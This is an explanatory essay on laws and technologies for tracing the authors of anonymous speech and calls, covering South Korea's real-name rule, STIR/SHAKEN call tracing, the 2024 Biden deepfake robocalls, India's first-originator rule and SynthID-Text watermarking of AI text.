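England's Licensing Act of 1662 required printers to put their names on whatever they printed, and to name the author if the official who licensed the book asked. Tracing the author then depended on the printer's willingness to talk. In 1664 the government executed the printer John Twyn for treason over a book that defended rebellion, and he died without naming its author.

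Parliament went further in 1799, when it feared a revolution like the French one. Under the Unlawful Societies Act, owners had to register their presses, and printers had to put their name and address on each paper. Printers also had to keep a copy of every job for six months, with the customer's name and address written on it, and show it to any magistrate who asked. Officials could therefore trace a pamphlet to its printer and, through the printer's file, to whoever had ordered it, though that person might be a go-between. An AI company does much the same when it writes its name into each picture and logs the account that requested it.

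In 1983 Romania's communist government issued a decree that required typewriter owners to register with the police and hand in a fresh sample of their type every year. Letters wear and slip out of line differently on each machine, so police could compare an anonymous leaflet with the samples. In her memoir *Burying the Typewriter*, the poet Carmen Bugan describes how her father, the dissident Ion Bugan, registered one typewriter and typed leaflets against the government on another, which he hid in the ground, so the police had no sample that could match them. Police arrested him in 1983 after he drove through Bucharest with protest placards on his car, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

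The register hadn't led police to Bugan, but a rule like this can lead to punishment even when tracing fails. Owning an unregistered machine is itself an offence, so police who find one don't have to connect it to any leaflet.

### Two anonymous leaflets

The US Supreme Court has twice struck down laws that required people to put their names on leaflets. *Talley v. California* (1960) involved a man whom Los Angeles had fined $10 for handing out leaflets that called for a boycott of businesses that discriminated in hiring. City law required every handbill to give the name and address of whoever wrote or printed it and whoever had it distributed. The city said the requirement helped it find people responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel.

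The majority replied that the law covered every handbill, not just fraudulent or libellous ones. It reasoned that fear of reprisal might deter "perfectly peaceful discussions of public matters of importance". It cited England's press licensing laws as a warning, and the *Federalist Papers*, which argued for the US Constitution under a pseudonym, as an example of what anonymity can protect. Three justices dissented, partly because nobody had shown that the man would be harmed by giving his name.

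Ohio had a stronger case in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), because its law applied only to election material. The state had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 over leaflets against a school tax, some of which she had signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio argued that voters should know who was addressing them and that requiring names helped it deter and detect campaign lies.

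The court gave the first argument little weight because the name of a private citizen whom readers don't know hardly helps them judge a leaflet. South Korean researchers later quoted this passage in a study of their own country's rule (Han and Kim, discussed below). The court took the second argument more seriously and accepted that preventing fraud matters especially during elections. But Ohio already banned false campaign statements directly, and the naming rule also applied to people whose leaflets were true. The majority did not rule out narrower identification rules. In dissent, Justice Scalia argued that people who have to sign their names are less likely to lie, and pointed out that every state except California had a similar law.

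Both sides thought accountability mattered but disagreed about how much lawful speech a state may put at risk to achieve it. Neither side had figures on how many people would stay silent.

### How the Korean rule worked

In 2005 a photograph spread online of a young South Korean woman who hadn't cleaned up after her dog on the subway. Internet users published her name, age and school. *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* (Kim, 2007) reports that police failed to catch these users because they had posted without their real names. Most internet users had opposed a real-name rule in 2003, but opinion shifted after this case. Parliament passed a real-name rule in January 2007, and it took effect that July.

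Anyone who wanted to post on a covered website first had to verify their identity. The site usually had a credit-rating company check the person's name and resident registration number, a 13-digit national identifier. The person could then post under a nickname, and other readers saw only that. But the site had to keep the verification record until six months after the post came down, so the record of a post that stayed up could be kept indefinitely. These details come from the Constitutional Court of Korea's 2012 judgment on the rule, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc*.

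The rule initially covered 35 large websites and the sites of 1,150 public bodies. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users for all types of site, and the number of private websites covered rose to 153, then peaked at 167 in 2010. APC, an international network whose South Korean member campaigned against the rule, links this expansion to the criticism of the government's beef import negotiations that spread quickly online in 2008. Blogs and social networks stayed outside the rule because the regulator treated them as private spaces.

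### Did comments become less abusive?

The two biggest portals, Naver and Daum, began a trial on 1 July 2007. That month the Taliban kidnapped 23 Koreans in Afghanistan, and users posted a great deal of abuse about the hostages on the portals. A Daum spokeswoman told Kim that the measure had "hardly worked", while a ministry official said that nasty posts had "plummeted". Both could have been right, since one news story can attract a lot of abuse even in a month when the total falls.

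The regulator's own later figures show only a small improvement. Malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007, and their share fell by 0.9 percentage points in 2008, according to a Korea IT Times article quoted in Global Voices' *South Korea*. The comparison is also weak. The rule was already in force for the last five months of 2007, so the baseline may include comments written under it. Angry political argument in 2008 could also have hidden a larger benefit.

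Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system*, compared posts and replies on a well-known community portal before and after the rule. Slander and swearing fell in replies but not in the posts that started discussions. Abusive replies declined only when the original post was also abusive. The rule may therefore have made people less likely to answer abuse with abuse, but no less likely to start it. However, the study covered only the ten days before the rule and the ten days after, so a few heated threads could have affected the result.

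The largest study is Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012). They collected just over 2 million posts, written between 2005 and 2010, from a political forum on a major portal, and a smaller set from a newspaper's forum. Portal users posted under nicknames. The newspaper already displayed users' real names, so the rule should have changed little on its forum. Cho and Kim searched for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, such as vulgar nicknames for politicians, in the 60 days before and after the rule began. They made the same comparison for 2006, when there was no rule.

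| Share of posts, 60 days before → after | 2007, rule begins | 2006, no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Portal: swearing | 5.2% → 3.7% | 6.0% → 6.7% |
| Portal: slander | 31.2% → 27.7% | 29.2% → 33.5% |
| Newspaper: swearing | 4.7% → 4.7% | 6.9% → 5.2% |
| Newspaper: slander | 18.9% → 17.7% | 21.6% → 17.8% |

(For slander on the portal after the rule, the paper prints 22.7%, but its own counts give 27.7%.)

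On the portal, abuse rose in 2006 and fell in 2007. Subtracting the 2006 change from the 2007 change gives an estimated drop of about 2 percentage points in swearing and 8 points in slander. On the newspaper forum, where the rule should have had little effect, the same subtraction gives increases of nearly 2 points in swearing and 3 points in slander. Differences of 2 or 3 points can therefore arise from ordinary changes in the news. This makes the portal's drop in swearing weak evidence, but its larger drop in slander is harder to dismiss.

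Cho and Kim report that the improvement was mostly among people who posted often. Among those who wrote 16 or more posts a month, the share of posts with swear words fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. But few of the people who had been swearing seem to have stopped altogether. Of 199 portal users who swore in the month before the rule, 32% swore again in the month after, compared with 30% in 2006. The people who swore before the rule may have sworn less often afterwards, or newcomers may have been more polite.

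The paper's aggregate figures are more reliable than its analysis of individual users, which seems to contradict its main finding. That analysis shows a 30-point drop in repeat swearing among people who posted only once a month, and an increase among the heaviest posters. The statistical model compares each group in 2007 with all the 2006 users together. People who rarely post have few chances to swear twice, so they would show less repeat swearing in this comparison even if the rule had no effect.

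By 2012 the pattern had reversed. The government had announced it would drop the rule, and some news sites stopped verifying commenters while others continued. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, studied 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the two-week election campaign that April. They found abusive words in 18.1% of comments on the sites that still verified identity and 11.5% on the others.

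This comparison doesn't establish that verification made people ruder. Only five of the 26 sites still verified commenters, and they weren't randomly assigned to do so, so they may have had angrier readers to begin with. People who wrote ten or more comments produced 48% of the comments on the verifying sites and 21% on the others. Cho and Kwon suggest that the inconvenience of verification may have driven off casual commenters and left the most opinionated. That is plausible, but the difference could have existed before the rule.

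Cho and Kwon found abusive words in 10.7% of comments by people who logged in through a social network account, which let other readers see their profile, and in 17.0% of comments by others. People may care more about what acquaintances think than about a record that police might request. But those who chose to show a profile may have been politer to begin with.

The studies' results differ partly because they made different comparisons: replies with posts, one year with the previous year, or some sites with others. The change they measured was also smaller than the rule's name implies. Cho and Kim mention in a footnote that most large Korean websites already verified identity at sign-up, so existing users didn't have to do anything new. For those users, the main change in 2007 may have been publicity, which reminded them that the authorities could find them. A reminder probably works best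 when it is new, which would fit both the fall in slander in 2007 and the absence of any visible benefit five years later. Because most large sites already verified identity, the small effects in South Korea don't show how much would change if a government ended anonymity where people really had it.

None of these studies counted how many offenders police identified only because of the rule. They therefore provide evidence about deterrence but almost none about detection.

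### Did lawful commenters fall silent?

Woo and colleagues found that after the rule began, there were fewer posts and replies, they came from fewer internet addresses, and more posts were deleted. Fewer people wrote more than five posts a day. Slander did not decline among the remaining posts, although it should have if the rule had mainly removed abusive posts, so many of the missing posts were probably lawful. This is the best evidence that the rule discouraged legitimate speech, although it too comes from a short period on one portal.

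Evidence from Daum suggests a smaller, temporary effect. *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Cho, 2013) found that participation in a leading discussion forum, apparently Daum's Agora, fell at first but not in the long term. In Cho and Kim's figures for what seems to be the same forum, posts fell by 10% in the first 60 days, from about 20,100 to 18,100 a month, and the number of people posting fell by 4%. Over six months, posts more than doubled compared with the six months before the rule.

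Verification may have deterred some people despite the six-month result. South Korea elected a president in December 2007, and an election campaign would bring many posts to a political forum under almost any rule. It is impossible to tell how many more people would have joined in without verification. Still, posts on the newspaper's real-name forum grew by only 12% over the same period. The portal's much faster growth is hard to reconcile with a severe and lasting loss of speech there.

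In October 2007 the ministry published its own evaluation, which found less malicious commenting and no chilling effect. The ministry had an interest in reporting success. The rule's opponents often treated any drop in the number of comments as lost speech, although losing malicious comments might be a benefit.

Counting comments also misses people who moved to other sites. Han and Kim (2011) make this point in *Effectiveness of the Internet Real-Name Verification Law*, which reports a survey of 683 people who read or wrote about politics online. Younger, more progressive and more politically active users were more likely to oppose the rule, and people who viewed it negatively were more inclined to use sites it didn't cover. The survey measured intentions, and few people may have acted on them. But if any users left, they were probably the ones who contributed most to political debate.

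### Leaving for sites without the rule

In April 2009, YouTube refused to verify its South Korean users. Instead, it turned off uploads and comments for anyone whose country setting was South Korea. Users could easily evade the rule by changing that setting. According to Global Voices, the regulator considered punishing YouTube's owner, Google, and then decided to exempt it. Korean companies complained that they had to pay for verification and security while a foreign competitor did not.

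Some sites avoided the real-name rule by letting people comment through social network accounts, which it didn't cover. The technology news site Bloter.net closed its comment section in April 2010, when the regulator added it to its list of sites covered by the rule, and reopened it three months later with a system of this kind. Han and Kim report that about 110 organisations had adopted such systems by March 2011. That month the regulator announced that it would not apply the rule to them for the time being. Enforcement would have had little success, because the regulator had no practical way to make Facebook and Twitter verify Koreans' identities.

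Fewer users switched to foreign sites than one might expect, given how easy it was. Koreans called this "cyber asylum", and Han and Kim describe it as largely confined to political commentators and very active forum members. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, also mentions popular commentators and government critics who took refuge in services such as Google and Twitter. Most people stayed with the sites where they had friends, a reputation and a familiar language. By contrast, someone who switches AI picture generators leaves no friends or reputation behind.

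In Asia Economy's *Political Circles Snapping at Every Opportunity*, an official at a Korean portal says that the real-name rule caused domestic platforms to decline and benefited YouTube. The rule may have helped YouTube, but YouTube also grew rapidly in countries without such a rule.

People could also evade verification without leaving, by using somebody else's name and registration number. A trace would then lead to the wrong person. Critics warned in 2007 that the rule would increase identity theft, but there seems to be no good estimate of how often commenters used another person's details.

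### The 2011 breach

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate, a portal, and Cyworld, a social network, both owned by SK Communications. The stolen data included names, mobile numbers and email addresses. The following month the government said it planned to scrap the real-name rule, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011).

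Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that the rule made the breach worse, and the Korea IT Times article claims that the rule had turned Korean websites into prime targets for hackers. Nate had been subject to the rule from the start, since it appears in a 2007 notice of the first sites covered, *제한적본인확인제본격시행* (2007).

But the rule didn't create most of this database, because large Korean sites were already checking identities at sign-up, and any portal that offers email and messaging will hold its users' contact details. Hackers could have stolen 35 million records without the rule, though fewer of them might have contained a verified name. The rule's clearer effect was to prevent companies from reducing the risk. A covered site could not stop collecting identities, or delete the verification record while a user's comment remained online. The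 breach shows the harm a compulsory register can do when its security fails, but it doesn't show that the rule caused the theft.

### The 2012 ruling

Three internet users and a news site challenged the rule, and on 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court struck it down unanimously. The court accepted that the rule had a legitimate aim and a suitable method. It rejected the claim that verification amounted to censorship, because officials didn't review what people wrote. But it found that the rule restricted more than it needed to and achieved too little to justify the restriction.

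The court reasoned that the rule was unnecessary because police could already identify most offenders from internet addresses and other traces. An offender might use someone else's computer to avoid being traced, but could just as easily use someone else's name and registration number to get past verification. Victims could also ask a site to remove or block a post, sue for damages or press charges. The court objected that the rule applied to everyone all year, whatever they wrote, and treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". The rule also shut out foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no registration number.

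The court found no evidence in the regulator's own research that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly under the rule. It added that users could avoid the rule by using foreign sites, and that social networks, which the rule didn't cover, were replacing the forums it did cover.

The court strongly defended anonymous speech, but not a right to be untraceable. Its main alternative to registering everybody in advance was to trace suspects afterwards, using records that exist for other reasons. How well that works depends on what records internet companies keep and for how long, which the court didn't examine.

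Hwang (2013), in *제한적 본인확인제 위헌 결정과 인터넷윤리 법제에서의 시사점*, considers the lack of data one of the decisive reasons for the ruling. He writes that the government had assumed verification would reduce defamation, but repeated surveys never conclusively proved this. His criticism is somewhat more credible because Han and Kim list him among the rule's earlier defenders. Leitner's *Identifying the Problem* (2009) had reached a similar conclusion three years before the ruling, calling the rule "relatively ineffective" against online libel and proposing to let portals choose whether to verify their users.

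Choi, Choi and Lee (2012) judged the policy more favourably. In *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea*, they drew on a survey and a study of the public debate to call it "a partial success", mainly because it kept public support despite the possible restrictions on speech. Public support matters in a democracy, and it suggests that many Koreans didn't find verification oppressive. But a popular rule can still fail to reduce abuse, and people who never post anything controversial may not notice how it harms those who do. A better argument for partial success is the fall in slander that Cho and Kim found on the portal, and the fall in abusive replies that Woo and colleagues found.

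### Elections, public bodies and phone numbers

The 2012 ruling left a separate election rule in place. During campaigns, internet news sites had to verify the name of anyone who posted support for or opposition to a party or candidate, and delete posts that lacked a verification mark. The National Election Commission could obtain the verification data on request. The court had upheld this rule in 2010, reasoning that false rumours spread quickly online and that a short campaign leaves no time to correct them. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021) reversed that decision, holding that the rule violated rights to anonymous speech, press freedom and control over personal data.

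Public bodies may still require identity verification on their websites. Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* reports that a man who had tried to post on several such sites, including that of the National Human Rights Commission, challenged this requirement and lost by five votes to four. The majority thought that forums run by public bodies call for more responsibility because they deal with matters of public interest and are open to everyone. It also held that deleting posts or punishing offenders afterwards would not work as well as verifying people first, although in 2012 the court had considered such remedies sufficient for private websites.

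The four dissenters argued that anonymous speech needs more protection, not less, in a forum that exists to discuss public affairs. Their view is closer to the American rulings, in which the political content of a leaflet strengthened its author's claim to anonymity. People who complain about a public body on its own website also have an obvious reason not to give it their names.

ETNews reported in 2019 that most South Korean internet companies still used a real-name system even though the general rule had ended, with large sites verifying accounts by phone. The Constitutional Court of Korea has upheld compulsory identity checks for mobile phone contracts. A comment under a nickname can therefore still be traced to an account, then to a phone number, and then to whoever signed the phone contract.

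## Following a trace between companies: phone calls and forwarded messages

South Korea's Constitutional Court thought police could trace most offenders after the event from records companies already keep. American phone companies trace fraudulent calls this way. A call may pass through five or six companies, and each knows only which company passed it the call, so someone has to follow the call backwards one company at a time. The TRACED Act of 2019 added a mark to the call itself by requiring phone companies to digitally sign the caller's number.

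### How a phone company signs a call

Callers who use internet phone services can often choose which number the recipient sees. A business may use this to show its main number, but the same feature lets a fraudster show a bank's. Displaying a false number to deceive people is called spoofing. Phone companies have been deploying STIR/SHAKEN, the technical standards against spoofing, for roughly five years, according to Olivia Trusty, a member of the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026).

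Suppose a dentist's office phones a patient. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, describes what should happen:

1. The dentist's phone company decides how much it can vouch for. Level A means that it put the call on the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Level B means that it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number. Level C means that it can't vouch for either, as when a call arrives from abroad.
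2. The company writes the number, the level and its own name into a small record, signs the record with a secret key and sends it along with the call.
3. Any companies in between pass the record on.
4. The patient's phone company uses a matching public key to check that the record is genuine. It can then take the level into account when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

An industry body decides which phone companies may sign, and 11 approved organisations issue the certificates they need. As with Content Credentials, a valid signature shows who signed and that nobody has changed the record since. The level is only the signing company's judgement of its customer.

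### How many calls arrive signed

The best regular figures come from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software and measures the calls that its customers receive from other phone companies. In August 2026, 54.8% of those calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the company had recorded and up from 38.4% a year earlier, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025* (2025) attributes the low figure to older, non-internet links between companies, which lose the signature even when a call was signed correctly.

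TNS (2026), another vendor, reports that 85% of traffic between the seven biggest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. The system is therefore weakest among small carriers, where fraudsters can most easily find a careless provider.

TransNexus also reports how many signed calls its software identified as robocalls, meaning automated calls. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

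| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls within that level | Robocalls per 10,000 calls received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

(The three levels add up to less than 54.8%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.)

A call signed at level A was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as one signed at level C, so the level helps a company decide which calls to examine. But level A calls are so common that they still made up about 39% of these robocalls, and a filter that let through every level A call would miss that 39%.

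Other figures submitted to the FCC support this. One company reported that 48% of illegal calls had a level A signature. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half were signed at level A or B. Not all of those signatures were improper, since a company that signs at level B makes no promise about the number.

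### Why a valid signature doesn't mean an honest caller

Even an accurate level A signature shows only that the caller has the right to use the number. A fraudster can rent a number and make fraudulent calls from it. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that signing can help people spot a faked number but "does not let them know who is calling".

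The company that signs a call may not know who is calling or whether the number belongs to the caller. A business can get its numbers from one phone company and make its calls through another, which has to take the business's word that the numbers are its own. And if a small reseller sells phone service to a fraudster, the larger company that puts the call on the network may know only the reseller.

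Some companies have little wish to find out, because they earn money from every call they carry. Among the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls in TransNexus' August 2026 data, 71% of signed calls had level A signatures. Other carriers are careless too. A carrier can't verify a customer's right to use an invalid number, yet according to figures that TNS gave the FCC for the first half of 2025, smaller carriers put level A signatures on 57% of their calls from invalid numbers, and some of the largest carriers did so on about 8%.

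Criminals can also break into an honest business's phone system and make calls from it. The phone company then knows its customer and has verified the number, but neither it nor the business knows who is calling. A stolen account at an AI company creates the same problem.

The FCC's May 2026 proposal would require the company that deals directly with the caller to choose the level, and would generally stop companies from accepting unsigned calls over internet links. These rules would help with resellers and missing signatures, but not with hacked phone systems or fraudsters who rent their own numbers.

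### Fewer complaints

Complaints to the FCC about deceptive caller ID fell from 57,075 in 2021, when large carriers had to start signing calls, to 29,180 in 2024, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Complaints about sales calls to people who had opted out of them also fell at first, but then rose from 57,917 in 2023 to 73,028 in 2024. One complaint can count in several categories, so these figures can't be added together.

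Bercu (2025), who runs the industry group that traces calls, told Congress that complaints about unwanted calls had fallen by more than 77% from their 2018 peak. That peak came three years before the signing requirement, so other measures, such as call blocking, must explain some of the decline. Some people may also have stopped bothering to complain. And fraudsters have been moving from mass robocalls to live calls aimed at particular victims, which could produce fewer complaints while costing each victim more.

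### Traceback

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, traces suspicious calls to their source. It starts with the company whose customer received the call. That company looks up which company passed it the call and enters the name in a shared online portal. The group then asks the named company who passed it the call, and repeats this until it reaches the company that served the caller or a company that can't or won't answer.

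Tracing a call resembles the way ATF traces a gun, but in reverse. Government investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company in the chain. Since January 2024, phone companies have had to answer trace requests within 24 hours. The average trace in 2024 involved 4.9 steps between companies, according to a letter from the Industry Traceback Group (2025). If every company took the full 24 hours, a typical trace would take about five days.

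The group made 5,014 traces in 2024, of which 3,606 concerned robocalls and the rest live calls. This is a tiny number compared with the billions of unwanted calls that Americans receive, but one traced robocall can represent a campaign of millions. In 69% of completed traces, down from 84% in 2023, the originating company warned the caller or cut off service. These percentages combine warnings with disconnections, though a warning is a much weaker result, and they don't measure how many callers signed up with another company.

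Signatures contain the signing company's name, which could in principle let investigators skip the steps in between, but in practice they often point to the wrong company. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises a filing in which the group reported that the originating company had signed the call in only 65% of traces. In about 1,000 others, a company that only carried the call had signed it at level A or B, which are reserved for the originating company, so the signature wrongly identified it as the source.

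Fraudsters have also adapted to traceback. Some impersonate legitimate phone companies, and more companies now claim that they can't find the traced call in their records. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, the company said that someone had hacked its customer's system or account. That is sometimes true, but it is also an easy excuse. In 2025, at least 30 companies a month appeared in the group's traces for the first time.

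Others use SIM boxes, machines holding many SIM cards, which make bulk calls look like ordinary mobile calls and avoid signature checks. Rupy (2026) reports in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* that using them costs more than the older methods and requires equipment inside the United States. Traceback may therefore have made fraud more expensive and moved some of it within reach of American police. The share of traces that ended abroad fell from about half in 2020 to less than 10% in 2025, which fits this explanation. However, the group relies on phone companies to report where they are based.

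### Stopping calls and punishing callers

Traceback has been better at stopping calls than at getting anyone penalized for them. In 2021 one operation made more than 5 billion robocalls about car warranties in three months. After the FCC told phone companies to act against those calls, they fell by 80% within 24 hours, according to Rupy. Rupy helped to develop the Traceback Group and now represents companies fighting fraud, so he has reason to choose favourable examples. Still, a fall that steep within a day of the order is hard to attribute to anything else.

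The FCC can also remove a phone company from the network. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) ordered other companies to block all calls from 14 providers that had broken its robocall rules. The FCC can block a provider without knowing who made the calls, as long as it knows which company the provider is.

The FCC reports that it issued only one fine in 2024 under the main laws on robocalls and caller ID, and that neither it nor the Justice Department collected any money under those laws that year. The fine was for a set of calls that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice.

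### The New Hampshire calls

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a recorded call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The recording urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary doesn't prevent anyone from voting in November. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the operation made 9,581 of these calls.

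The displayed number belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping run a campaign for Biden in the primary. Confused voters began phoning the former chair, who reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put many of the calls on the network, had signed 3,978 of them at level A, accepting its customer's assurance about the number without checking. The signatures were therefore wrong about the number, but they correctly identified Lingo.

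**Call records** led to the person responsible. The Traceback Group identified Lingo, and Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a calling company under the same ownership, and Voice Broadcasting's client, a political consultant, Steve Kramer. The FCC's source for Kramer's name is Life's response to a subpoena, dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls. A list of calls could not have shown what Kramer ordered, but the companies also had emails in which he supplied the recording and the list of voters and chose the number to display.

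ElevenLabs, the voice company, played a smaller part. Pindrop, a firm that detects fake voices, analysed the recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had produced it. News reports in late January said that ElevenLabs had suspended the account involved. But to describe ElevenLabs' role, the FCC relied on Pindrop's analysis and a news interview, not on ElevenLabs' own records.

Those records would have led to a street magician, whom Kramer had hired to make the recording for $150. Kramer later said that the magician didn't know how Kramer would use it. An AI trace could therefore have identified the person who typed the request without identifying the person who arranged the calls. Investigators would still have needed the magician's emails or payment records to connect him to Kramer.

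The witness, the magician, told NBC News on 23 February that he had made the recording for Kramer, who had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer publicly admitted responsibility three days later. If Life's response of 7 February included Kramer's name, investigators had known it for more than two weeks by then. The magician's account was still valuable because it explained how the recording was made and probably prompted the admission. He also said Kramer had told him that nobody could trace the call because it was spoofed, but spoofing changed the displayed number, not the companies' records of where the call came from.

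The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the case was serious. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo settled for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought. The FCC's chairwoman warned anyone planning similar calls, "We will find you and you will pay" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). The FCC found Kramer, and he never contested the fine, but in December 2024 the FCC referred it to the Justice Department for collection.

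New Hampshire also prosecuted him on more than two dozen criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Fortune, 2024). He didn't deny arranging the calls, but he argued that the primary wasn't a real election, because the national Democratic Party hadn't approved it, and that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because the recording never gave Biden's name. Although the trace had identified the right person, a jury acquitted him in June 2025 of all the charges it considered.

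### India's search for the first sender

Phone companies could trace Kramer's calls because they record which company each call comes from. WhatsApp has no comparable record of where a forwarded message began. It uses end-to-end encryption, so the company passes along data that only the sender's and recipients' devices can read.

In February 2021 India ordered messaging services with more than 5 million registered users in the country to make such a trace possible. A court or an authorised government official can require a service to identify the "first originator" of a message. An order is allowed only for serious matters such as national security, public order, rape or child sexual abuse material, and only when officials have no other, less intrusive way to find the person. The service doesn't have to disclose what any message said. These limits are stricter than those on many of the registers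 described earlier, although an order doesn't always need a judge's approval.

However, the service must already have marked or logged everybody's messages to answer even one order. American traceback also depends on records of everyone's calls, but phone companies would keep those anyway to bill one another.

Engineers and officials have discussed two main ways to comply:

- **A tag on the message.** The computer scientist V. Kamakoti proposed this in a 2019 court case. When someone writes a message, the app attaches the sender's phone number, which it can encrypt so that only WhatsApp can read it. The tag stays on when people forward the message. Police who obtain a copy from any recipient can ask WhatsApp to decrypt the tag.
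- **A log of fingerprints.** Indian officials suggested this later. The app calculates a hash, a short code derived from the message's exact content, and WhatsApp records who sent each hash and when. Police supply a message, and WhatsApp calculates its hash and looks for the earliest sender.

Both methods can identify the wrong person. Someone using a modified app could put another person's number in a tag. Digital signatures would make this much harder, but wouldn't help when people copy a message instead of forwarding it. Suppose a woman sees an alarming video on a website, saves it and sends it to her sister to ask whether it is true. The sister forwards it, and it spreads. Even an accurate tag would name the woman as the first sender, although she neither made the video nor meant to spread it.

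Matching messages by hash can also identify the wrong source. Cropping a picture or adding a space to a text changes the hash completely, so the earliest record of the altered version leads to whoever made the change. Thousands of people may also send the same short message independently, and the earliest sender in the log would appear to be its source. A log of hashes also weakens secrecy, because anyone with access could test whether a particular person had sent a known slogan or document.

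The rule itself creates another false attribution. If a message began abroad, the rule counts the first person to send it within India as the originator. That makes sense if police want to know how a rumour entered the country, but someone who only forwarded the message can then appear in an investigation as its source.

The Indian government had in mind the killings of 2017 and 2018, when mobs killed dozens of people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread, many of them through WhatsApp. It argues that privacy is subject to reasonable restrictions, that it will use the power only for serious offences when other means have failed, and that a company of WhatsApp's size can find a way to comply without giving up encryption. Finding the first sender of a rumour like these might well help if that person invented it on WhatsApp and everyone else forwarded it unchanged.

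WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021. It argues that the rule violates the rights to privacy and free speech, goes beyond the law under which the government issued it, and would break end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp could tag or hash messages without being able to read them, but it could then link their content to a sender, which it promises users it can't do. In April 2024, with the case still undecided, WhatsApp's lawyer told the court that the service would leave India if forced to break encryption. The requirement was still in the rules in February 2026, when India's AI labelling amendment extended it to synthetic material.

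WhatsApp has tried to slow rumours without identifying anyone. In April 2020 it restricted users to forwarding a message to one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. Later that month it reported a 70% fall in the number of such messages sent. The figure comes from WhatsApp itself and doesn't measure how many of the messages were false or harmful. Unlike a trace, the limit takes effect while a rumour is still spreading, and it works just as well when nobody knows who started it.

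## How AI output is marked, and how often the mark can be read

A phone company's signature disappears when a call crosses an older link between networks. A watermark in text is harder to lose by accident because it is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. The best documented method is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

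### A pattern in the choice of words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. SynthID-Text leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the draw. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the procedure:

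1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number, the seed.
2. From the seed it calculates several scores for each possible next token, each of them 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same four tokens always produce the same scores.
3. It draws a set of candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely word may come up more than once.
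4. The candidates meet in pairs. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first score wins, and chance settles ties. The winners meet in a second round, which uses the second score, and so on until one candidate remains. That candidate becomes the next token.

Take the words "The weather today was cold and", which Anthropic uses as an example. Suppose the tournament has two rounds and the software draws "grey", "overcast", "windy" and "grey" again, with these invented scores:

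| Candidate | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 0 |

"Overcast" beats the first "grey", "windy" beats the second, and "overcast" beats "windy" in the final. After four different tokens the scores would be different and "grey" might win, so the watermark doesn't favour any word overall. Averaged over all possible seeds, each word keeps the probability that the model gave it. (Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, with a mathematical shortcut that avoids drawing a billion candidates.)

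To test a text, a detector with the same key recalculates the scores of each token from the four tokens before it, then takes the average:

Score of the text = sum of all the tokens' scores ÷ (number of tokens × number of rounds)

"Overcast" contributes two 1s. Human authors choose words without using the key, so ordinary text averages about 0.5, while marked text averages more. Detection doesn't require the model or the user's request.

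The mark's strength depends on how often the software draws two different words to compare. In the first round, if the words differ, each has an even chance of scoring 1. The winner scores 0 only if both do, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average score is 0.75. If the software draws the same word twice, there is no choice to make and the average stays at 0.5. If *c* is the chance of drawing the same word twice, the average first-round score is 0.75 − 0.25*c*. After "2 + 2 =", the model is almost certain what comes next, so *c* is close to 1 and the mark almost disappears. Later rounds add less than the first because earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice of words.

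A detector therefore works best on long passages in which the model had many acceptable ways to continue, and poorly on short answers, exact facts and computer code.

### How often a detector finds the mark

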